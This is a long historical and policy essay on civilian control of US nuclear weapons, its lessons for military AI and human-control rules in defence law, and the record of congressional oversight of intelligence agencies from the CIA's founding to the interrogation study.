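In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, military leaders asked for custody of nuclear weapons. They argued that handing the weapons over during an emergency would waste time and that the people who might have to use them should be familiar with them. Truman refused. According to the diary of his defense secretary, James Forrestal, Truman did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one.

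In April 1951, days before he dismissed MacArthur, Truman made an exception and let the air force take nine nuclear cores for possible use in the Korean War. President Eisenhower transferred many more weapons, and by the time he left office in January 1961 the armed forces held roughly nine-tenths of the stockpile. President Johnson transferred the remaining finished weapons in 1967.

Eisenhower did this for three reasons. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 and was building long-range missiles, so a handover that took hours might come too late. The stockpile had also grown from about 50 weapons in 1948 to more than 18,000 in 1960, far too many to distribute in a crisis. Finally, engineers had begun to seal the core inside the weapon. This made weapons quicker to use, but it also removed a civilian safeguard that had depended on the commission holding the core separately.

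### Predelegation and the first war plan

Eisenhower also gave some commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances without a new order from him, which is called predelegation. They could use nuclear weapons to defend American airspace, and they could retaliate for a nuclear attack if they had no time or no way to reach the president. Eisenhower signed the basic authorisation in 1957, and more detailed instructions reached senior commanders by the end of 1959. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, later obtained many of the documents.

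If only the president could order nuclear retaliation, an enemy might hope to prevent it by destroying Washington. Predelegating this authority to commanders made such an attack less tempting, but it relied on their judgment in circumstances where mistakes were most likely. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate commander might start a nuclear war if he faced a substantial Soviet military action and could not reach the president.

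Civilians had approved predelegation, so it did not break civilian control in the narrow sense, but voters did not know about it. Johnson approved updated instructions in 1964, and during that year's election campaign he assured the public that the president alone controlled nuclear weapons. Later instructions remain partly classified, so historians cannot say with confidence when predelegation ended or whether it ended completely.

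Kennedy also inherited a war plan that left him few choices. The armed services had prepared separate lists with many of the same targets, so Eisenhower ordered them to write a single plan. Planners at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, finished the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, in December 1960. In its full form, the plan would have sent more than 3,000 nuclear weapons against about 1,000 targets in the Soviet Union, China and eastern Europe.

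General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, briefed Kennedy on the plan in September 1961. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who published the briefing in 1987, shows that the plan nominally contained fourteen options, but that these differed mainly in how many hours the forces would have to prepare, and so in how many weapons they could launch. A president had almost no way to strike only Soviet military bases, or to spare China if it had not joined the war. Lemnitzer advised against carrying out only part of the plan, because the parts depended on one another.

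According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, objected that it was wrong to kill millions of Chinese people in a war that might not be theirs. Shoup could object because he had seen the nuclear war plan, which most elected officials had not. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had the plan rewritten to separate military targets from cities, and a more flexible version came into force in 1962.

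This left open whether the planners would follow civilian guidance. According to Kaplan's *The Bomb* (2020), Franklin Miller, a civilian official in the Pentagon, began leading a review of the war plan in 1989. His team found that the planners in Omaha had been aiming far more weapons at many targets than presidential guidance seemed to require. Presidents had issued new guidance several times since 1961, but few civilians had been allowed to compare it with the list of targets. Risa Brooks judges civilian control by whether civilians scrutinise plans as well as issue orders. By that standard, control over the war plan was weak for almost thirty years.

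### Coded locks

The joint committee of Congress did notice another problem when some of its members visited NATO bases in Europe in December 1960. Allied aircraft there stood ready to take off with American nuclear bombs. The bombs were legally in American custody, but the members found that a lone American sentry with a rifle might be all that could stop an allied pilot from taking an armed aircraft. Harold Agnew, a physicist who went with them, returned to Los Alamos and asked whether engineers could put a lock on the weapon itself.

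A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons assigned to NATO. The early versions were electromechanical switches in the arming circuit. Later versions accepted longer codes and disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses. The locks restored some of the control civilians had lost when they gave up the cores, because an officer who had the whole weapon still couldn't set it off without the code.

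Officers worried that the right code might not reach them in a war. Strategic Air Command resisted locks on its bombs, which were not fitted with them until the 1970s. The navy resisted for longer, arguing that a submarine might lose contact with the country when its missiles were most needed. For decades, submarine crews could physically have launched without a code from outside if several officers on board had cooperated.

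The land-based Minuteman missiles had a different coded device in their launch system. Bruce Blair, who had been a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the code to eight zeros and left it that way until 1977. He recalled a checklist that required crews to make sure the dials showed only zeros. When Blair told McNamara, the former defence secretary who had pressed for the locks, McNamara said he was shocked and wanted to know who had authorised it.

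The air force told Congress, in a reply that Foreign Policy reported in 2014, that no one had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Blair had seen the equipment himself, but he was describing it thirty years later. The air force has access to the records but an obvious interest in the answer, and no declassified document has settled the dispute. If Blair was right, McNamara spent years believing in a safeguard that the people it was meant to restrain had switched off, which they could do because they were in charge of setting the code.

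### Always and never

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), his study of this history, Peter Feaver describes an "always/never" dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give the order and never to work otherwise, but most measures that help with one make the other harder. Civilians can favour "never" by keeping the weapons locked or in their own hands, which Feaver calls assertive control, or favour "always" by trusting officers with the means and authority to use them, which he calls delegative control.

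Suppose, for example, that one officer can launch a missile, and that in a crisis this officer has a 1 in 100 chance of launching without a valid order and a 1 in 100 chance of failing to launch with one. If the rules instead require two such officers to act together, the chance of an unauthorised launch falls to 1 in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). But either officer can now block a valid order, so the chance of failure rises to almost 2 in 100 (1 − 0.99 × 0.99). These numbers are made up, but they illustrate a trade-off that makes requiring a second officer very attractive in peacetime, though a commander might resent it in war.

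The calculation assumes the two officers err independently. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) argues this is often untrue in large organisations. Some scholars think backups, training and strict discipline can make a dangerous system highly reliable. Others, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, expect serious accidents in any complicated and tightly connected system, because small faults combine in ways no one planned for. Sagan compared both theories with the record of American nuclear forces and found more support for Perrow's than he had expected.

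One of Sagan's cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were hurrying to get the first Minuteman missiles ready, and they improvised in a way that let crews launch without the usual outside controls. The officers were loyal and were trying to make sure the missiles would work when needed, but they weakened the safeguards against unauthorized launch.

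Sagan also shows how a safeguard can create a new danger. In the 1960s the air force kept a B-52 bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the radar. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar, the base and the bomber would have stopped transmitting at the same time, much as they might after a Soviet strike.

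None of these incidents led to a nuclear explosion or a war. That could mean the safeguards worked, but Sagan thinks luck may explain a good deal of the record. A very safe system would probably go forty years without a catastrophe, but a system with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year would also do so about two times in three (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67).

### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, data from a test that simulated a large Soviet missile attack entered the live warning system, and screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado and at other command posts showed the attack as real. The air force sent up fighter aircraft, missile crews went to a higher state of alert, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Within minutes, officers had checked data from the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles,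 and found no sign of an attack.

Early on 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two incoming missiles and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. This time the displays in different command posts did not match, and the sensors again showed nothing. The same fault recurred three days later. Engineers traced it to a computer chip that cost less than a dollar. The system continually sent a test message with zeros in the field for the number of missiles, and the faulty chip had changed some of the zeros to twos.

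Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, came close to waking the president during one of these alarms. According to Robert Gates's 1996 memoir, an aide phoned Brzezinski in the middle of the night to report a massive attack, then called again to say the alarm was false shortly before Brzezinski was due to call Carter. Historians have not firmly established which night this was.

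The officers could recognise the errors because the sensors did not depend on the computers that had failed. In another made-up example, a warning system gives two false alarms a year, and a real attack comes once in 500 years. Over 500 years there would be 1,000 false alarms and one real one, so launching on an alarm alone would almost certainly start a war by mistake. If a separate sensor always detected a real attack and wrongly confirmed only one false alarm in 1,000, an alarm reported by both would have about an even chance of being real. Those are still terrible odds for a nuclear launch, but far better than 1 in 1,001. If the second sensor shared the first one's faulty chip, its agreement would add no evidence of an attack.

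Congress also investigated. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in October 1980 that, over eighteen months, 147 alarms had been serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack might be under way. The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) reported on the warning computers in 1981. The air force built a separate testing facility to keep simulated attacks off the live system. Congress learned of this technical failure in a highly classified system soon enough to influence the repairs, partly because the alarms were hard to conceal after setting so many people and aircraft in motion.

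### Who can stop the president?

The president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons, without the agreement of Congress, the defense secretary or any officer. A national security document of September 1948 gave him the decision, and later presidents kept it. In Truman's time, the main purpose was to keep military officers from making the decision.

A military aide stays near the president with a briefcase that holds the war plan's options and a means of communication. In a crisis the president would normally confer with advisers, choose an option and prove his identity with a code from a card. The Pentagon's command centre would then send the order to the crews. The advisers may object but have no veto. Land-based missiles could launch within minutes of the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, as with any other weapon, but few would have the time or information to judge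 whether a nuclear order was illegal.

Feaver testified about this system to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 2017 and distinguished two situations. If the military wakes the president to warn of an attack, everyone expects an order and there is little time to question it. If the president wakes the military and asks for a nuclear strike without any crisis, many people would have to help, and they would have time to ask why. The second situation involves more human checks than the formal rule suggests.

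Officials reportedly tried twice to add a check. In August 1974, as the Watergate scandal was forcing President Nixon from office, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the military to consult him before acting on any unusual order from the White House, including a nuclear one. Reports of this appeared within weeks of Nixon's resignation, and Schlesinger later confirmed the outline. No written order has been found, so it is unclear exactly whom he told and what they would have done.

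The later episode came on 8 January 2021, two days after supporters of President Trump stormed the Capitol. In *Peril* (2021), Bob Woodward and Robert Costa write that General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called in the officers who ran the command centre. He reviewed the procedure for a nuclear launch, told them he had to be part of it, and had each confirm that they understood. That September, Milley told the Senate that he was not in the chain of command and had not tried to put himself there. He said he was reminding officers of an existing procedure that required his advice.

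Schlesinger was a Senate-confirmed civilian, and ordinary military orders already went through his office. Milley was a military officer. If he only reminded people of the procedure, he was within his role. If he meant that officers should not act without his agreement, a general was limiting an elected president, which Truman had tried to prevent by keeping the decision for himself. Many people welcomed both interventions, but each depended on one person's private judgment. A rule that lets officials improvise a veto could also be used to obstruct a president who was acting properly. The question of what to do about a civilian leader who misuses the armed forces extends beyond nuclear command.

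### What carries over to AI

Civilians controlled nuclear weapons partly by controlling physical objects. Making a warhead takes scarce material and large factories, and a government can count its warheads, guard them and check that none is missing. Even when the American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, someone could still verify the count.

Software is much harder to control in this way. A technician can copy a model in minutes without removing the original, so an inventory would not reveal the copy. An update can change what a system does without changing its name or casing, so civilians who approved it in January might be responsible for a rather different system by June. A model that sorts intelligence or defends a network also works all day, unlike a bomb, which sits in a bunker until someone decides to use it. Requiring an unlocking code for every use would make the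 model almost worthless, so its users will usually press harder for it to always work when needed than for it to never work without authorization.

The contrast has limits, because the most capable models need large data centres, which governments can guard and count, and cryptography can restrict who is able to run or alter a model. An armed drone could also require a coded authorisation before its weapon would work, much as a nuclear bomb does. These measures would most closely resemble a permissive action link where use is rare and delay is tolerable. For a drone that has to work when an enemy jams its communications, commanders could make the navy's argument against locks with about as much justification.

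The history of the codes and the war plan applies more directly to military AI. Whether a lock protects civilian control depends on who sets it and whether civilians can check the setting. The same would be true of a limit on where a drone may fly or a rule that a human must confirm each target. The 1961 plan shows that human planners, like planning models, can narrow the president's options in a decision that is formally the president's to make.

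Predelegation is probably the closest precedent for authorising an autonomous weapon. In both cases, someone with authority decides in advance what may be done, with which weapons and under which conditions, and the decision about a particular attack is made later, without that person. Supporters of both make similar arguments, that communications may fail and that waiting for an order may mean losing. Civilians who authorise an autonomous weapon are therefore doing something their predecessors did in the 1950s, and they need to ask the same questions about who holds the authority, what triggers it, when it expires and whether they can take it back.

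The main difference is who decides that the conditions have been met. Eisenhower's instructions went to a small number of senior officers, who had to judge whether an attack was real and whether the president was out of reach. They could decide that the instructions weren't meant for the situation they faced, whereas an autonomous weapon applies the test built into it. In 1979, the warning screens would have met the conditions of a machine designed to treat them as sufficient, but the officers checked a second source, which contradicted the screens.

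David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes Perimeter, a Soviet system developed in the 1980s to guarantee nuclear retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. Designers considered making it fully automatic, but the government chose to leave the final decision to people, even though it had little public oversight and greatly feared a surprise attack. The leadership would first activate the system in a crisis. If the system then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leaders, authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker, who would decide whether to launch.

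Eisenhower could have named every commander he had authorised to use nuclear weapons, whereas a defence ministry might install one targeting model in thousands of drones. Copies of a model tend to share its mistakes, so having a second copy confirm a target would be a weak safeguard.

### Rules on AI in nuclear launch

Governments have come closer to agreement on keeping people in charge of nuclear launch than on almost any other limit to military AI. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a journal article on costs and benefits, lists meaningful human control first among its five principles. But it also describes possible benefits from AI in other nuclear work, including predicting when equipment will need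 maintenance and planning operations. It is therefore difficult to decide how much of the process around a launch decision a rule should cover.

Congress first considered a firm ban. In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and three House members, from both parties, sought to keep AI out of launch decisions. In 2024 the House approved a version of the ban for the fiscal 2025 NDAA, the annual defence policy law. *Why Humans, Not AI, Should Control Nuclear Weapons* (2024), by the Quaker lobbying group FCNL, describes the provision, which would have barred federal money for launching nuclear weapons with autonomous systems that lacked meaningful human control. FCNL supported it, but negotiators replaced it with a statement of policy.

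That statement is now law as section 1638. It states that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The safeguards it names are the functioning of the weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. Including message checks makes the section broader than a ban on automated launch, since a forged or misread order could also start a war. But *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation, gives the section's official title as a "Sense of Congress", the form legislators use to express an opinion. It doesn't cut off funds, as the House version would have.

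The United States and China reached a similar position a month before that law passed. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An analysis from the John Quincy Adams Society (2025), a foreign policy network that favours restraint, describes the emphasis on human control as a modest but significant way into wider arms control talks. The statement is a political commitment, not a treaty. It doesn't define human control or provide for inspections, which would be hard to design because neither government would want to show the other the software in its nuclear command system. It is still useful because each government has said publicly what it regards as unacceptable, and officials on both sides can cite it against colleagues who want more automation.

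A Senate committee has revived a proposal for a binding American ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA on 10 June 2026 and, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026), approved it by 18 votes to 9. Section 1647, as reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would forbid the secretary of defense to use autonomy or AI for "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The bill exempts several kinds of system, such as some defensive weapons and cyber tools judged non-lethal, from its general rules on human oversight, but not from the nuclear ban. Congress could still make an exception in another statute.

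The ban is narrower than it might seem because it applies to the secretary, while the president decides whether to launch. A president who relied heavily on a model's advice would still be making the decision, at least formally. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the committee did not adopt a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a few days earlier. The bill text from Gillibrand's office (2026) also lists nuclear command, control and communications among the "high-consequence" uses of AI. That approach addresses more of what went wrong in the Cold War, when no machine had the power to launch and the trouble usually lay in the warnings and plans that reached a decision-maker.

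A law can also require a person to make a decision without giving them enough time to make it well. Section 1511 of the same bill would prevent the Pentagon from lowering the alert level of its land-based missiles in fiscal 2027. Supporters think a high alert level deters attack. It also preserves the option of launching within minutes of a warning, and the less time a president has, the harder it is to question what a warning system reports.

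The Senate ban had not become law by late October 2026. On 23 July the Senate withdrew a motion to take up the bill, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill that the full House had passed with one that still had only the Senate committee's approval. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include limits on military AI in the final act.

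Negotiators will have to reconcile the two versions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* reports that the House draft did not strengthen the requirements for human control of autonomous weapons. The House lost its own nuclear ban at this stage in 2024, and the Senate committee could lose this one too. If it does, the fiscal 2025 policy statement will remain in place, and the Pentagon will still be able to change its internal rules.

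## What has oversight of the intelligence agencies caught, and what has it missed?

Congress soon heard about the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980, but intelligence agencies rarely do anything as noticeable. They work in secret, their targets often never find out, and most legislators cannot read their files. The same would be true of a classified AI system on a military network. American legislators have been seriously trying to supervise secret agencies for about fifty years, and their record is good evidence of how much civilians can find out.

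### Congress before 1974

Congress created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947 and left a few senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees to supervise it. The CIA's *The Agency and the Hill* (2008), a history by L. Britt Snider, describes how little they did. The Senate Armed Services Committee's subcommittee on the CIA met once in 1951. Meetings usually had no transcript, and members gave any notes to the agency for safekeeping. The agency often wanted more attention than it got, and its legislative counsel recalled that the main problem was getting members "to sit still and listen".

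In April 1956 Senator Mike Mansfield forced a vote on creating a joint intelligence committee with its own staff. During the debate he asked Senator Leverett Saltonstall, one of the CIA's overseers, whether the agency ever refused to answer questions. Saltonstall replied that the difficulty was his own reluctance to seek information he "would rather not have". The Senate rejected the plan 59 to 27.

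Legislators did have plenty of contact with the agency. According to a CIA review of a book on the period, the director appeared 27 times before 16 committees in 1958, but no member of Congress heard of the U-2 spy plane until the programme was a year old, when the director went to Saltonstall's house and told him about it.

This system failed over Chile. In 1970 President Nixon told the CIA to keep Salvador Allende, a Marxist, from becoming president there, first through propaganda and then by arranging a military coup. The agency's records contain no sign that it told its overseers about either effort. After the press reported part of the story in 1974, Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which required the president to approve each covert action personally and report it to Congress.

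### The Church Committee

That December, Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War. The Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate and chose Frank Church of Idaho to lead the inquiry. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*, his committee had up to 150 staff, questioned some 800 witnesses and reviewed 110,000 documents in about 16 months.

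The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) reports that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters over twenty years. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had obtained millions of private telegrams through a secret arrangement with three telegraph companies. The FBI had investigated the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, for more than twenty-five years, although a report in the first year of the investigation had found that the NAACP tended to avoid communists.

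Presidents had often known about such work or asked for it. The committee found that every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Nixon's had let agencies gather political intelligence, though agencies also hid some improper programmes from their superiors. A parallel House inquiry under Otis Pike concluded that the CIA had been "utterly responsive" to the president. If civilian control means control by the executive alone, much of this was civilian control working as intended, but Congress and the courts had failed to supervise the agencies.

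The Church Committee established that American officials had plotted to kill Fidel Castro, but presidential responsibility was hard to prove. The committee found no document in which Eisenhower or Kennedy authorised an assassination.

Several reforms followed. President Ford banned political assassinations in an executive order, as the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021) recounts. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. In 1978 Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges decide in secret whether the government may spy on suspected foreign agents inside the United States. They normally heard only from the government. The court rejected 11 of more than 33,000 applications through 2012, so it seemed to approve them with little scrutiny. But its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, reported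 in 2013 that about a quarter of recent applications had changed substantially after judges questioned them.

### The covert action law and its exception

A covert action is an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) explains that the president must sign a "finding" that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. If there is no time to write the finding first, it must be written within 48 hours. A finding cannot authorise something that has already happened, and it must say which agencies will take part and whether outsiders will help or pay. The president then reports it to both congressional intelligence committees. Separate and generally looser rules apply to military operations.

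The committees cannot veto a covert action, but they can object in private, and Congress can withhold money. Congress first ended a covert action that way in February 1976, when it cut off CIA aid to two armed groups in Angola. A finding also makes a particular president responsible for a particular operation. The Church Committee had looked for a document that did this and had not found one.

The law's exception for the most sensitive operations grew out of the Iran hostage crisis. In January 1980 the CIA smuggled six American diplomats out of Tehran, disguised as a film crew, and that April the armed forces failed to rescue the other hostages. President Carter didn't tell the committees about either operation until it was over. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that the president might tell a smaller group next time. Under a law passed that year, a president facing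 "extraordinary circumstances" may notify only eight people: the party leaders in each chamber and the two senior members of each intelligence committee.

Brookings' *Reference Sheet on War Powers Reporting* (2020) describes later restrictions on this exception. The president must give written reasons for using it, and the other committee members must receive a general description of the finding. After 180 days, the president must give them access to the finding or explain why not.

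For sensitive intelligence work that is not covert action, the agencies have often briefed only the four committee leaders. No statute requires or regulates this custom. According to the Congressional Research Service (2019), no one takes notes or keeps a written record of these briefings. A leader alarmed by a briefing cannot consult an expert or later prove what the briefer said.

### Why secrecy silences the alarms

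The "police patrols" and "fire alarms" in Feaver's theory of military obedience come from the study of Congress. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) answered the charge that legislators neglect oversight by arguing that they sensibly prefer to wait for complaints. Routine inspections, the police patrols, take time and mostly find conduct that no voter minds. If legislators instead set up fire alarms, by giving citizens, interest groups and courts the means to object, other people do the searching and legislators win credit for helping someone with a grievance.

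A hypothetical example shows the appeal of relying on complaints, and how secrecy can remove it. An agency takes 1,000 decisions a year, and ten of them unlawfully harm someone. Staff who inspect 50 decisions at random will find an average of 0.5 harmful ones. If the victims complain in eight cases out of ten, legislators will hear of eight without inspecting anything. But if the programme is secret and only one victim in a hundred finds out and complains, legislators will hear of an average of 0.1, a fifth of what the inspections find.

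The Church Committee had already noticed that secrecy can keep victims of government abuse from challenging it. Japanese Americans interned during the Second World War knew what was happening and could go to court, but people whose letters the CIA had opened usually had no idea. Competitors and reporters, who report problems at ordinary agencies, know little about secret ones, and an employee who speaks out may go to prison.

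Legislators therefore need to make routine checks on secret agencies more than on others. *Governing in the Absence of Angels* cites research by Joel Aberbach finding that routine checks had become more common than responses to alarms in some areas of domestic policy, so legislators can change their habits. In intelligence, however, the academic website E-International Relations describes attention that arrives with each scandal and then fades.

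In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), Amy Zegart blames Congress more than the executive for this pattern. She argues that intelligence oversight has few electoral rewards. A senator from Iowa can win farmers' support by understanding farm subsidies, but can hardly mention a knowledge of spy satellites to voters at home.

Few members of Congress arrive with any expertise in intelligence either. Zegart's *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, an essay from the same year, found that only two of the 535 members of a recent Congress had worked in an intelligence agency. Both committees long had term limits, and Bob Graham, a former Senate chairman, said that his colleagues spent half of their eight years learning the basics. The Senate has since abolished its limit. The Senate intelligence committee had 34 staff in 2007, down from 40 in 1977, while the staff of the Armed Services Committee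 had grown by 59 per cent.

Zegart's third problem is that the committees that study the agencies do not control the money. In 2004 Senator John D. Rockefeller IV revealed that the Senate Intelligence Committee had twice voted to cancel a secret satellite programme. The New York Times reported that the programme's cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion and that the satellites could take pictures only in daylight and clear weather. The appropriations committees, which handle the whole defence budget, had kept funding it.

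She also finds that the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings in 2005, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Hearing counts are weaker evidence than the satellite case, because a committee can learn a good deal from staff visits and documents, and an agency may drop a bad idea for fear of having to explain it. In the satellite case, the experts on the committee had reached a view, and officials could still bypass them.

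### Iran-Contra

In the Iran-Contra affair, the committees suspected the truth and asked the right questions, but officials lied to them. The Reagan administration was supporting the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. In December 1982 Congress barred aid meant to overthrow that government. In April 1984 the Wall Street Journal reported that the CIA was behind the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. William Casey, the CIA's director, pointed out that he had mentioned the mining at two committee hearings, but he later apologised for giving inadequate notice. That October, Congress barred the CIA from supporting the contras, directly or indirectly.

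The operation then moved to the staff of the National Security Council, in the White House. Oliver North, a marine officer there, helped to arm the contras with money from foreign governments and private donors, so he didn't need money from Congress. The administration was also secretly selling missiles to Iran to try to free American hostages in Lebanon. Reagan signed a finding for the sales on 17 January 1986, but the administration did not tell Congress. North used some of the profits to supply the contras.

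Both committees repeatedly asked in 1985 and 1986 whether the government was behind the contras' weapons, and officials denied it. North misled members of the House committee in August 1986. His superior, John Poindexter, knew that money from Iran was going to the contras, but investigators never established that Reagan knew.

Foreigners exposed both parts of the Iran-Contra affair. On 5 October 1986 Nicaraguan forces shot down a plane carrying supplies to the Contra rebels and captured a crewman, who said he believed he was working for the CIA. On 3 November a Lebanese publication reported the US arms sales to Iran. Justice Department officials then found a memorandum linking the sales to the Contras, and on 25 November the attorney general announced that money from the sales had been diverted to them.

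Congress and the president closed several of the gaps. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reports that Reagan issued a directive in 1987 requiring written findings and banning retroactive ones, and Congress put similar rules into law in 1991. The requirement to name outside participants and funders would also cover an operation like North's. But the punishments did little to deter another attempt. Appeals courts overturned North's and Poindexter's convictions because their testimony to Congress, given under immunity, might have influenced the trials, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other officials in 1992.

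### Bulk telephone records

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush authorised the NSA to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. From 2006 the surveillance court ordered telephone companies to hand over the records, relying on a section of the Patriot Act that let the government demand records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The records included the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said.

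In this case, the executive had told the court and the intelligence committees. Other members of Congress could read a classified summary before they renewed the law in 2011, although the House committee did not pass on the letter telling them about it. Voters could read the statute, but few would have guessed that "relevant" records meant nearly everybody's. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew how the government had interpreted the law, warned that year that Americans would be stunned when they found out.

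On 12 March 2013 Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden had sent him the question a day earlier and knew the answer was false, but he could not say so publicly without revealing a secret. That June the Guardian published one of the court's orders, which Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied. Clapper apologised to the committee and called his answer "clearly erroneous".

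All three branches had approved the programme, and the chairs of both intelligence committees cited this as evidence that oversight had worked. But the court had heard no opposing lawyer, and the legislators who objected could not make their case to the public. A senator who learned in a classified briefing how the Pentagon was using a targeting model could easily be in the same position as Wyden, unable to explain an objection publicly.

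The approval did not last long under public scrutiny. In January 2014 a federal privacy board reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation of a threat to the United States. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the Patriot Act had never authorised it. The following month Congress ended bulk collection, provided for outside lawyers to argue before the surveillance court, and required the government to publish the court's significant opinions, with redactions where necessary.

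Opinions declassified in 2013 showed that the judges had been stricter than many people assumed. The NSA was supposed to search the records only with numbers it reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the agency had been checking new records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. Judge Walton concluded that the rules had never worked properly and temporarily made the NSA get permission for each search. In 2011 another judge found that part of a separate programme violated the Constitution because it was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. The court caught serious faults that the public would probably never have noticed, but it depended on the government to report them honestly.

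### CIA interrogation

The CIA began to hold suspected terrorists in secret prisons in 2002 and used waterboarding, sleep deprivation and other brutal methods on some of them. It was already using these methods when it briefed the leaders of the intelligence committees that September. The participants later disagreed about what the briefers had said. Officials also disagreed about whether the programme was a covert action. Secrecy News noted in 2009 that Dennis Blair, then director of national intelligence, had told the Senate it was not, but that a former CIA director disagreed. If Blair was right, the programme should never have qualified for the eight-leader exception.

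The Washington Post revealed the CIA's secret prisons in November 2005. The full intelligence committees learned about the interrogation methods on 6 September 2006, the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. By then, according to the Senate's later study, the CIA had held 117 of its 119 known prisoners.

In December 2007 the New York Times reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The Senate Intelligence Committee sent staff to read the written records of those sessions, and in 2009 it voted for a full study. Its staff examined more than six million pages at a CIA site in Virginia. The study ran to about 6,700 pages, and the committee published a summary of roughly 500 pages in December 2014. The committee concluded that the interrogation methods were not an effective way to get intelligence, and that the CIA had wrongly held at least 26 people and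 given inaccurate information to the White House, the Justice Department and Congress.

During the research, the staff found an internal CIA review that supported some of their conclusions. CIA officials suspected the staff had obtained it improperly, and in January 2014 the director, John Brennan, told the committee's leaders that his officers had searched the staff's side of the shared computer network. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, described the search publicly in March, and Brennan denied that the agency had hacked into the Senate's computers. In July the CIA's own inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the computers. Brennan apologised, but a review board he had appointed recommended no discipline.

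The study came too late to help almost everyone the CIA had held, but it affected the law. In 2015 Congress limited all government interrogators to the methods in the army's field manual, which does not allow waterboarding. A president who wanted to revive the programme would have to change or break that law.

### What oversight costs

Intelligence officials have long argued that scrutiny makes their work harder and sometimes gets people killed. In December 1975, while the Church Committee was investigating the agencies, gunmen murdered Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens. Some blamed the inquiry, but it had not named Welch, and a magazine hostile to the CIA had already identified him. The Pike Committee's report, however, did leak after the House voted against publishing it.

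Reporting rules can also deter useful operations. By 1978 eight committees were entitled to hear about every covert action, and the CIA's deputy director, Frank Carlucci, told the House that the agency's covert action capability had become "moribund". Congress responded by cutting the number of committees to two in 1980. The rescue from Tehran is also a good argument for allowing delays in telling Congress, since one careless remark could have gotten the six diplomats killed.

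Officials also complain that legislators approve operations in private and condemn them later. More than 50 senators received information about the CIA's war in Laos in the 1960s. Stuart Symington had visited Laos, but he denounced the war as "a secret war" once it became unpopular. Former CIA directors also objected that Senate staff interviewed none of the officers involved for their study of CIA interrogations. The staff relied on documents and earlier interviews, partly because a criminal investigation was under way.

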